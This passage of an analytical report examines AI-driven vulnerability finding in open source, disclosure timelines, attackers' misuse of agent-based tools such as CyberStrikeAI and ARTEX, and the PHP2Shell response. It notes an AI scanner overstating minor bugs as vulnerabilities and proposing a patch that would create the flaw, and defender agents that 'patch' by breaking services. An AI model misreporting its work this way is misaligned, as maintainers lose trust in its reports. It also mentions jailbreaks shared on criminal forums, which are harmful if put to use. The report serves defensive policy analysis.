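| Real, but a duplicate | 11 (11.3%) | No separate count |
| An ordinary bug | No separate count | 36 (80.0%) |
| Invalid, or no bug at all | 1 (1.0%) | 4 (8.9%) |

The two columns reflect different standards. The testers applied Anthropic's criteria, while curl's maintainers used their own definition of a vulnerability, which they had recently tightened for the lowest grade. Security engineers working with OpenAI had also examined curl earlier in the year, so few serious flaws may have been left to find. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities.

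One of the scanner's reports on curl had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who trusted the scanner's generally good record and accepted its patches without reading them would have made curl less safe.

### The work that falls to maintainers

Stenberg had to split the bundle into separate issues and spread them over several days to ease the load on his team. He found the reports much too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to study the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November, and nobody had yet looked at another 23 that the scanner had labelled as ordinary bugs. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had run into them. Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if later findings were equally trivial.

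curl also received reports from sources other than the scanner. According to Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, about ten new reports arrived each day during one week. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, because more people were submitting changes written with AI that they didn't seem to understand.

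On 26 October, curl began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy for maintainers who were close to their limit. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so the change removes most of the private correspondence. It also lets outsiders help assess reports and write fixes. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports the policy and wants other projects to adopt something similar. However, attackers can read about minor flaws before there is a patch, and a flaw that looks minor may be more serious than the maintainers realise. This seems a reasonable risk for a project with too few people to fix everything.

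OpenSSL's experience sounds better. Arapov, of the OpenSSL Corporation, told Pogorelec's publication that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He now considered Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. His account is compatible with Stenberg's, since both found the technical quality high. An engineer can quickly confirm a serious flaw from a working exploit, but may have to discuss at length whether a minor one matters.

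Most projects have few people to share this work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects examined, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a different approach, announced in June with the security company Trail of Bits. Engineers review every finding before a maintainer sees it. They first ask the maintainers what help would be most useful, which may be patches or testing instead of more discoveries. The engineers then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, reproduce the evidence, and compare each finding with the project's documentation and threat model. They remove duplicates, correct severity ratings, and prepare patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers still decide what to accept and how to disclose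 it.

During the five-day first sprint, the engineers worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of issues, got dozens of patches merged and improved some projects' tests. They also used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day, which Trail of Bits estimates would normally take several weeks. Such a lab can keep finding flaws after the engineers leave, but someone then has to deal with them.

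OpenAI says the models produced many false positives, which appears to conflict with the single invalid finding in Anthropic's test. The companies used different models at different times, and Anthropic's sample may already have been filtered automatically. OpenAI doesn't say how many findings the engineers discarded. That number would show how much work the review saved maintainers and whether findings from newer models still need review.

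Trail of Bits committed its whole research organisation to the initial effort, so the approach is expensive and hard to extend to thousands of projects. More than 30 projects had signed up when the effort was announced, while 680 had received reports from Anthropic by November.

### Choosing between speed and review

Reviewing a report before sending it saves maintainers time, but the delay matters if an attacker might find the same flaw. In the curl figures, there were nine reports for each confirmed vulnerability, compared with about 1.1 for each finding that met the standard in the test of serious findings. If, for illustration, a maintainer spent two hours on each report, she would need 18 hours per vulnerability at the curl rate and a little over two at the other.

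Severity therefore seems a better basis for the choice than a general preference for speed or accuracy. A possible critical flaw in a widely used library justifies an immediate report, since a false alarm wastes a few hours and a delay could harm millions of people. An immediate report is much harder to justify for a minor flaw that no user has ever encountered. Anthropic could send such findings as ordinary bugs, in small batches, or hold them until a maintainer asks. It already gives its outside firms the serious findings first, so OSS Scanner is most useful for delivering serious findings that the firms haven't reached.

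How vulnerabilities are reported should also depend on what the project has agreed to. A project that enrols in OSS Scanner has agreed to do its own checking and can stop at any time. Projects that haven't enrolled should get reports that have already been reviewed, at a pace they have accepted. Anthropic's policy broadly promises this.

A company can also use machines for most of the filtering and people for the rest. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, did this. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The average of 16.5 reports per project is still a lot for a small team, but far better than hundreds.

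Reports are easier to deal with when the recipients chose to scan their own code and can change it themselves. OpenAI says Codex Security scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June, and that reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. Its system automatically classified at least 500,000 more as fixed. These findings cover every severity, and an automatic classification is weaker evidence than a tested patch. But the contrast with 629 patches supports giving code owners tools as well as reports.

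Funding for repairs can help where time is short. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic's $35 million fund will support patches for widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that others can copy, and designs that eliminate whole classes of attack. However, the fund provides credits, which can't replace a volunteer's wages if she takes time off from her job.

### Removing exposed code from 25 projects

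Some improvements don't require finding individual vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic used the method Rohlf describes, reducing what attackers can reach, on 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected a security control. Claude then looked for code that was reachable without good reason and for conflicting settings.

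Eleven of the projects require users to log in, and all eleven had code that an attacker could reach before logging in. Claude judged this exposure unnecessary for 93 areas of the code. Requiring a login for one of these areas prevents attackers who can't log in from reaching any flaw in it, so a single change can reduce the severity of many future reports.

Claude also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without warning. In 94 of them, one setting switched off a protection. In one such conflict, which was 21 years old, the first setting required every client to prove its identity with a certificate, and the second was supposed only to delay that check but cancelled it. An administrator could have followed the documentation and still left the server open to anyone.

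An administrator who learns of a dangerous combination can often change the settings without waiting for a patch. Maintainers still have to review any software changes, and some users may depend on a feature that looks unnecessary. The 493 issues are Claude's findings, so the number of changes that maintainers accept will be a better measure of the benefit than the issue count. This work still offers more protection per change than fixing a long list of minor bugs, so it is a good use of maintainers' limited time.

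### How long to keep the details private

A developer has to decide how long to wait for a patch before disclosing a flaw, and how long to wait after the patch before publishing the full details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for shortening both periods. Models can help maintainers write fixes faster, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more of this rediscovery but doesn't give a rate.

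An event in May supports the second reason. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox during its safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking competition in Berlin. OpenAI says five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. This suggests that several of them had been relying on the same flaw.

If attackers have a chance q of rediscovering a flaw in any month, their chance of finding it within t months is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. The monthly rates here are invented.

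| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Attackers find it within one month | Attackers find it within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% |

When rediscovery was rare, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days carried little risk. At a rediscovery rate of 30% a month, attackers would know about most flaws by the deadline, while users would still have no warning. But a shorter deadline helps only if maintainers fix flaws sooner. If they can't, publishing a flaw after a month raises the chance that attackers know about it from 30% to near certainty. The case for a 30-day deadline therefore depends as much on maintainers' capacity to fix flaws quickly as on how fast attackers find them, and the number of unpatched reports suggests that many projects lack that capacity.

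Anthropic's exceptions deal with part of this problem. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update or flaws that require changes to an internet standard. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity. If nobody replies within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days, because secrecy then mainly keeps victims uninformed.

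The hardest cases are serious flaws that Anthropic reported more than 90 days ago and has not yet disclosed. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports. As Zorz points out, these flaws have already remained unfixed past a deadline three times as long. Publication might prompt a fix or persuade users to switch to other software. If nobody maintains a project properly, it would be safer to publish a warning and a temporary defence first, and to hold back the steps for reproducing the flaw for as long as possible.

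Attackers can learn a lot about a vulnerability from its patch alone. Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a public Firefox fix into an exploit in under an hour, and the Atlantic Council estimates that such exploits cost roughly $2,000 each. Waiting 30 days to publish the full details will do little to stop a well-equipped attacker who can read the fix. It does slow down less capable attackers, but it also withholds details that defenders could use to detect attacks.

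Thirty days is a reasonable default wait before publishing a flaw's details, but a developer should count from the fix's release and wait longer if few users have updated. Firefox's fixes took a median of 19 days to get from public source code to a release. If the 30 days began when a fix entered the source code, users would typically have only 11 days to install it before the details came out. Maintainers can protect users more by keeping the fix for a serious flaw out of the public source code until they can release it, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

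## Misuse of openly released security tools

Attackers can learn from published fixes, and they can also run published security tools. During 2026 they adopted several AI tools for penetration testing, most notably CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. Developers outside the frontier AI companies designed both tools to attack live systems with the owner's permission. Their misuse still matters for releases such as Anthropic's harness, because a publisher can't choose who downloads open code.

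### The CyberStrikeAI case

CyberStrikeAI combines more than 100 existing security tools with software that plans attacks and assigns set roles to AI agents. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* traces the tool to a developer in China who the company believes has some ties to the Chinese government. According to the project's page, people were supposed to use it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test.

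Attackers ignored this. By March 2026 researchers had linked the tool to someone who had broken into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, according to Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*. In October an attacker used it against at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that TrendAI found this attacker's server exposed. The platform had divided the work among 44 agents and written a report on each target in the same format. TrendAI says the organisations underwent "validation activity", so some may have kept the attacker out.

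Microsoft described a faster attack, on an internet provider. The attacker was reading subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, and planted malicious files on three connected servers within 13 minutes. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the compromised machines had been communicating with a server that displayed a CyberStrikeAI console. This links the tool to the attack, but Microsoft couldn't tell which actions the agents took and which a person took. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in and went on to take full control of victims' networks.

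ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September, about six months after the first reports of abuse. On 26 November the company discontinued the open-source version and removed it from GitHub, saying that attackers worldwide were increasingly using such tools. By then the project had more than 1,300 forks on GitHub. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found that some of these copies were still available after the removal.

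The number of forks of a security tool is a poor measure of how many attackers use it. Many people fork a project only to study it or keep a backup, and an attacker can download the code without forking it.

ThreatBook still offers a closed edition with more features, but only to businesses it has verified, so it has in effect moved from open release to vetted access. The change also helps the company commercially, since it no longer gives away a version of a product it sells, but the abuse was real and was reason enough for the change.

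### The Swiss, Italian and Google reports

Two days before ThreatBook's announcement, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* names ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples, and says the number of such agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. The agents exploit ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords and publicly known flaws, but find them much faster than a person would. The NCSC advised organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

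The NCSC first said attackers had succeeded in every case it knew of, but its head, Florian Schütz, soon put the figure at four of five attacks. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, but EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026) reports that none caused significant disruption. The true success rate is probably lower, because organisations are less likely to notice an attack that fails.

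Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency issued its own warning the same week, urging the heads of companies and public bodies to replace outdated technology, according to Sky TG24's *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026). The agency's incident response team said agents could combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack. It also said poorly organised attackers could now work at a scale that used to require skilled staff.

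Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. Its main finding, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), was that hackers had run a whole attack with an AI system called exploit_agent. The report also found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, so an alert defender has a chance to catch them.

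These reports suggest that the tools mostly let attackers do more of the same work. TrendAI writes that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and Constantin (2026) reports in *Swiss cyber chief* that Schütz made a similar point, saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. This is only partly reassuring. A small company with a default password on an old server used to be fairly safe, because few criminals had time to look for it. A tool that tries thousands of systems at once therefore adds the most risk for organisations that experts would not have spent time attacking.

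Published attack platforms also account for only part of the problem. TrendAI examined two other attackers who targeted Japan. One used a language model to speed up planning and tool-writing, and the other, an experienced operator, used AI only to develop tools and scripts. Withdrawing CyberStrikeAI would have done little to stop either.

### How much applies to a developer's harness

CyberStrikeAI and Anthropic's harness both lead AI agents through security work one step at a time, but they do different work.

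| | CyberStrikeAI | Anthropic's harness |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Live systems on a network | Source code |
| What a successful run produces | Access to a system, its data and a report | A repeatable crash, an analysis and a proposed patch |
| Control of compromised machines | Included | Not included |
| Model | A choice of several | Claude, unless someone rewrites the code |

Someone who misuses the harness still has to write an exploit, find machines that run the software, break in and avoid discovery. CyberStrikeAI, by contrast, helps with most of these steps. The harness is also little use for finding default passwords on other people's servers, since these don't usually appear in a project's source code. It would add almost nothing to the kind of opportunistic attack the Swiss described.

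The harness could, however, do more damage than CyberStrikeAI in one respect, because it looks for flaws that nobody has reported. Organisations can defend themselves against known flaws by installing updates quickly, as the NCSC recommends, but there are no updates for unreported ones. A capable group that found such a flaw in a widely used library could attack many well-maintained systems as well as neglected ones.

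As with earlier openly released tools, copies of Anthropic's project would remain even if the company deleted the original, including any copies that people had changed to use another model.

### Documented misuse of AI developers' tools

Neither the Italian and Swiss warnings nor Microsoft's and TrendAI's accounts of the CyberStrikeAI attacks name any security tool published by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

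This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Microsoft could identify CyberStrikeAI because its console was on a server that the victims' machines contacted. Someone who misuses Anthropic's harness searches source code on their own computer, and the victim sees only the resulting exploit, so investigators would have little chance of learning how the attacker found the flaw. Shirudo had been public for less than two weeks by early December.

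The nearest case involves DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* lists ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and "DeepSeek Harness – Red Team" as the tools criminals used most in Italy. In the last of these, a coordinating agent plans the attack and assigns tasks to five other agents, which gather information, look for flaws, break in and maintain access.

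DeepSeek did publish a harness in August 2026, but TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) presents it as a rival to one of Anthropic's general work products. DeepSeek describes it as a general-purpose system in which developers can swap any part, including the model, without changing the source code. Punto Informatico doesn't identify who made the "Red Team" version. An outsider could have assembled it from DeepSeek's parts, so its existence isn't evidence that DeepSeek released an attack tool.

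If an outsider did make it, a developer that held back its security harness but published a general-purpose one would gain less protection than it expected. A general-purpose harness already lets agents run commands, use tools and divide up work, and somebody can adapt it for attacks by adding instructions and security software.

### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Criminals have adopted both Metasploit, a free collection of exploits and testing tools released in 2003, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial product released in 2012. Cobalt Strike's owner screens buyers, but criminals have often used cracked copies that bypass the licence check.

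Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, found that the two tools accounted for about a quarter of the malicious control servers it detected in 2020. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020. These figures show that publishing a good attack tool can greatly affect which tools criminals use. The figures probably overstate the two tools' share of all attacks, because researchers can recognize and count their servers more easily than custom ones.

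Cobalt Strike's later history suggests that a publisher can reduce misuse long after release if it keeps working at it. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and a health industry group in obtaining a US court order against servers that ran cracked copies. In 2024 an international police operation reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which took down 593 of them. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. That figure is Fortra's own count, and some attackers had moved to alternatives such as Sliver, which is free and open source.

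Fortra could object to the copies themselves because criminals were using its program without a licence. The publisher of an open-source tool lacks this legal advantage, since an open-source licence normally lets people keep and share the code even if the publisher changes its mind about future versions. ThreatBook can ask a hosting company to remove a server used for crime, but it would struggle to get a fork removed just because it no longer approves of the project.

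### Withdrawing a tool

ARTEX provides the best evidence on what withdrawing a tool achieves. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked it to attacks by government-aligned groups. The Hacker News (2026), in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, reports that the security company Intezer counted 8,427 ARTEX consoles publicly visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. An English translation went up on GitHub on the day of the removal and had more than 6,900 forks by late November.

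The removal clearly didn't stop the tool from spreading, but the count doesn't show that the removal caused the increase. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, yet 831 had appeared by the time of the removal, so most of those probably date from September and early October, when use must already have been growing quickly. News of the attacks would have attracted attention whatever the developer did. The count also includes many researchers and authorised testers, and a console that moves to a new address is counted twice.

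Withdrawing a tool also works badly when attackers have substitutes. The attacker who broke into the internet provider later replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX called Hounded. This happened in the month before Microsoft's report, so ARTEX's developer had probably already withdrawn it.

A publisher can still have good reasons to withdraw a tool. Attackers lose the publisher's future improvements, though others may continue the work, and newcomers have to find a copy and decide whether to trust it. ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of forks. Honest testers should be wary too, because someone could hide malicious code in a copy to break into a tester's computer. Withdrawing early should also achieve more, since a publisher that removed a dangerous tool within hours, before many people had noticed it, might prevent most of the copying.

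### Helping defenders recognise a tool

Once copies of a tool are circulating, its publisher can tell defenders how to recognise them. The publisher knows the code best and can describe the files and network traffic the tool produces and how it behaves. The NCSC shares technical signs of these tools with infrastructure operators, and Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises organisations on defending against ARTEX and similar frameworks.

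Lists of addresses and files quickly become outdated. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so a scanner won't find a copy of it on the victim's machine. The Hacker News cites research by ReversingLabs, another security company, which examined 184 builds from 11 forks and saw agents replace blocked addresses within minutes. Behaviour varies less between forks. For example, log-in attempts at exact one-second intervals look suspicious whatever the attacker calls the tool.

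Publishers could prepare for misuse by giving a tool a recognisable mark before release. ARTEX has one by accident, because every build includes the same small browser icon, which Intezer used to count the consoles. About three-quarters of those consoles also used the default network port. A careful attacker would remove such marks, and Intezer's method can't count anyone who changed the icon, but thousands of users evidently left it unchanged. A harness that identified itself by default whenever it contacted another system would help defenders catch careless intruders without hindering honest testers.

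### Cutting off the model

A tool such as CyberStrikeAI needs a model to plan an attack. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can close the attacker's account, and the attacker's copy of the tool stops working until they find another model. The developer may recognise a published tool by its prompts, since those are public. It shouldn't block the prompts outright, because defenders use them too, but it could ask people who send them to verify their identity.

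Attackers have several ways round this. Forescout found criminal forums that advertised stolen subscriptions to commercial AI services and shared jailbreaks for their models. It also suggests that experienced criminals can delegate tasks to beginners, which makes a campaign less vulnerable to account closures. One of the attackers TrendAI studied targeted other organisations' AI services to get large amounts of computing at little cost, so a developer that closed an account used in this way would be cutting off a victim.

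Better detection helps a developer stop misuse, but it can lose much of its benefit if attackers have a good substitute for the developer's model. The share of misuse that the developer stops can be written as s × d × (1 − r), where s is the share of attackers who use its model, d is the chance that it catches one of them, and r is the share of those caught who carry on with another account or model. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of attackers use the model, the developer catches half of them, and 70% of those caught continue elsewhere, it stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%, of the misuse. If it instead catches 90% and only 30% of those continue, it stops 38%.

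Open-weight models are the obvious substitute, because people can download them and run them on their own hardware, where the developer receives no requests and has no account to close. Deleting the model from the developer's website would do no more than deleting CyberStrikeAI from GitHub did. Punto Informatico reports that all four tools in the Italian warning work with different AI models, so an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another without replacing the rest of the system.

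The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many attackers will rent computing power or use a company that runs the model for them. These companies have some control because they can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can then move to a less careful company. TrendAI couldn't establish which models the attackers in its three cases were using, so it isn't publicly known whether closing an account would have stopped them.

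## Measuring whether releases have helped defenders

Reports of misuse cover only the harms of a release. A developer also needs to know whether the release made anyone safer, and most published figures are far from showing that.

### From credits to prevented attacks

The table ranks five common measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Credits given | Defenders could afford to use a model | Whether they used it, and for what |
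| Flaws found | The model works on real code | Whether the flaws are new or serious |
| Flaws patched | Somebody repaired the code | Whether users have the repair |
| Patches installed | Fewer machines are open to attack | Whether anyone would have attacked them |
| Attacks prevented | People avoided harm | Little, but it is very hard to measure |

Suppose a programme leads maintainers to patch 100 flaws, 60% of machines get the patches, and attackers would have used three of the flaws. Then 97 of the patches prevent no attacks, and the other three protect only 60% of machines. A second programme that patched just those three flaws, but on every machine, would do more good with 97 fewer patches.

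Most of the published evidence consists of counts of flaws found or patched, such as Anthropic's dashboard and OpenAI's totals for Codex Security. Nobody can directly count attacks that didn't happen. The hacking competition in Berlin provides something close to such a count, since Mozilla's patch may have stopped attacks that several teams had ready. But such competitions normally report the flaws entrants find to the software's maker, so users probably gained less than they would have if the patch had stopped criminals.

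### What partners and other companies report

Some organisations with access to Mythos Preview have written about their results. According to the *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, an annotated reading list, Mozilla's engineers reported more Firefox security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous 15 months combined. Part of the increase may have come from searching harder rather than from having a better model. Firefox fixes reach users more reliably than fixes to a library that other programs must adopt first, because Firefox normally updates itself.

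Stenberg's post on Mythos announced one vulnerability in curl. curl has far less code than Firefox, and people had already examined it closely. A low count could mean that the model is weak or that the code is good. To tell which, a project would need to know how many serious flaws its usual methods would have found over the same period.

AI-generated bug reports have also taken up curl maintainers' time, which a fair measure of benefit would subtract. Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own* reports that Stenberg closed the project's bug bounty programme in January 2026, after a week with seven AI-generated submissions. The article also criticises AI developers for launching security products with figures from their own evaluations, which nobody outside the companies then reproduces.

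Cloudflare has run its harness on 128 code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*. That number doesn't show how much safer the code became. XBOW, which sells AI penetration testing, evaluated Mythos for offensive security. A good result would show that the model can attack systems, but it wouldn't show that any customer is safer.

Two companies have reported on speed and labour. The playbook describes how agents at Ramp, a finance company, found, validated and patched about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes. Frederic Bull, Gremlin's security officer, said in an interview that his team had handled about nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same staff (Zorz, 2026, *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead*). This suggests a large saving in labour, but if nine times as many reports arrived, the team may only have kept up,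 and its systems may be no safer than before.

All these organisations chose to publish their results. A partner that got little from a restricted model has less reason to write about it, so the published results are probably better than the typical partner's.

### OpenAI's internal security sprint

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives a more detailed account of the company's own repairs. The sprint that led to its Defense Factory covered more than 100 service areas, and OpenAI put the work ahead of everything except critical business operations.

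| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | 53 |
| Findings that agents identified as duplicates | 37% |
| Findings reproduced in a running system | 19.5% |
| False positives remaining after that test | 0.81% |
| Fixes that staff later rolled back | 0.53% |

The 53 issues closed on the first day show how quickly a company can act when its leaders make security a priority. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helped, because OpenAI had put existing findings in the same backlog, and staff may already have known about some of the issues.

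The findings outside the 19.5% were not necessarily false. Some tests could not run properly because of missing software or different settings, and OpenAI had to learn to distinguish these cases from real failures to reproduce a flaw. The low rollback rate suggests that the patches rarely caused serious trouble, but a patch that fails to fix a flaw can still leave the service running normally.

OpenAI also charted five full weeks of fixes, counting selected urgent and high-priority reports that staff had marked complete or resolved. It warns that this status does not mean anyone independently verified the deployed fix. This matters because follow-up checks found a gap between the patches engineers had merged and the fixes running across the company's machines. OpenAI then expanded its checks of deployed fixes, but did not let the system reopen issues automatically until it had worked out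 how to account for deployment delays.

By the ranking above, the weekly counts are evidence of flaws patched, and only the verified fixes count as patches installed. The playbook recommends a better measure: whether deployed fixes close exposures faster without breaking services. It also recommends tracking staff effort and cost.

OpenAI is an unusually favourable case because it owns most of the code in question, has its own cyber models, and could take people off other projects. A hospital that depends on outside suppliers for its software could not repeat the sprint.

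On 2 November OpenAI announced that the security company Cathedral would join its next sprint and use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defences. This could produce stronger evidence if Cathedral attacked a mix of repaired and unrepaired systems without knowing which were which, because OpenAI could then compare how often Cathedral got into each kind.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Experiments can test attack and defence under the same conditions. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites controlled contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. Across 23 contests, the defending agents did much better than the attackers, but not when the researchers applied stricter definitions of a successful defence.

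| What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The attacker gains entry | 28.3% |
| The defender patches a flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender patches it and keeps the service available | 23.9% |
| The defender also prevents every intrusion | 15.2% |

These percentages fit 46 attempts, two for each contest. Defenders patched a flaw in 25 attempts, and attackers got in during 13. But defenders kept the service available in only 11 and met every condition in 7.

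The advantage disappeared because a patch can stop an attack by breaking the service, as in repair benchmarks, and an agent can repair one flaw while an attacker gets in through another. In the original comparison, attackers had to achieve a result that mattered, while defenders only had to complete one step towards such a result.

Under the strict rules, the difference between the two sides could have been due to chance, but a real difference could easily go undetected in 46 attempts. The best rule depends on the defender. A shop might accept a few hours offline to stop a break-in, while a hospital may need its patient records at all times.

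Mayoral-Vilches also tested an AI defender on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. Attacks that fully compromised the unprotected robots failed to do so when the defender was running. Comparing the same machines with and without protection is a good design. But the test covered only two robots, and the defender came from Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics, so other groups need to repeat the result.

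### PHP2Shell, from discovery to attack

In October 2026, a real emergency tested many of the same things. It involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The security company Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol as part of Patch the Planet, and the cloud security company Wiz independently found both. OpenAI says it then spent two months working with maintainers, researchers and security providers to prepare fixes and other protections.

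*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had already known of the bug since about 2024. If so, the recent work may have mattered most for showing how dangerous the bug was and getting people to fix it.

Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Tsai quotes Amazon, which found an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the planned release, but could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports another early request, about 16 hours before the patches were released. OffSeq's decoys only imitate vulnerable servers, so they can record attempts but nobody can break into them.

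PHP's maintainers released the patches on 21 October. Many websites and Japan's banks went offline while they updated, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By the next day Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

Most of the attempts probably could not have worked. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) quotes Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck, who called many of the public exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". Most of these exploits could not get past a protection that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. McIntyre's team found a way past it, with a lot of work. Sanabria, a security practitioner, said Calif and Trail of Bits also seemed to have working exploits but had not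 released them.

A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded a successful attack on a decoy server. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October.

The security company Dream described the most serious case, a suspected Chinese campaign against firewalls that use PHP. The attacker found about 19,000 of them on the internet, narrowed these to 240 targets and compromised 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of them, the attacker only left a way to return later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attacker had built a private exploit for this type of firewall and combined it with a Linux flaw to gain full control. Dream also found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi, so AI probably helped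 both the attacker and the defenders.

### How quickly the patches reached machines

On 22 October, a day after the fix was released, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services running affected versions and about 1 million, or about 2.4% of the total, running a fixed one.

Wiz recorded much faster progress among the organisations it monitors. *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% within a week of disclosure. The number of organisations with at least one such machine fell by 47.9%. The second figure is lower because an organisation that repairs 99 machines and misses one still counts as vulnerable, and an attacker may need only that one.

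These are among the best published data on whether a fix reached users, but they don't separate patching from other responses, such as upgrading, retiring machines or taking them off the internet. Changes in what Wiz scanned could also have affected the totals. Wiz's customers already pay for a service that finds vulnerable machines, so they probably reacted faster than most organisations.

The protection may not last either. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes a later flaw that gave attackers another route to the same kind of attack. A server that was safe in October might therefore have needed another patch in November, which is a reason to measure exposure repeatedly instead of counting each repair once.

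### What PHP2Shell shows about release policy

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the response was an overreaction. Few break-ins were confirmed, but this may be because emergency patching prevented many attacks, or because the flaws were too hard to exploit on ordinary servers for mass attacks to work. Both probably contributed, and the disruption to banks and websites counts as a harm regardless.

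The case weakens one argument for withholding models, because restricting only the strongest ones would not have kept these flaws hidden. Calif found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on general sale, and Wiz found both separately. The case also supports giving defenders early help to search widely used software, provided that someone has the capacity to organise the repairs.

This evidence also supports publishing a fix without a working exploit. Public exploits mostly failed during the first days, while organisations were updating. Withholding working exploits did not stop the attacker who could build their own, but it probably kept less skilled criminals from attacking many more machines.

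The two months of preparation are harder to judge. They gave PHP's maintainers time to write fixes and let companies such as Cloudflare prepare protections. But more people also learned of the flaws during that time, and attackers had longer to find out about them. Nobody has publicly established how the information leaked, so the case can't show whether a shorter period or a smaller group would have been safer.

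### Time from disclosure to attack

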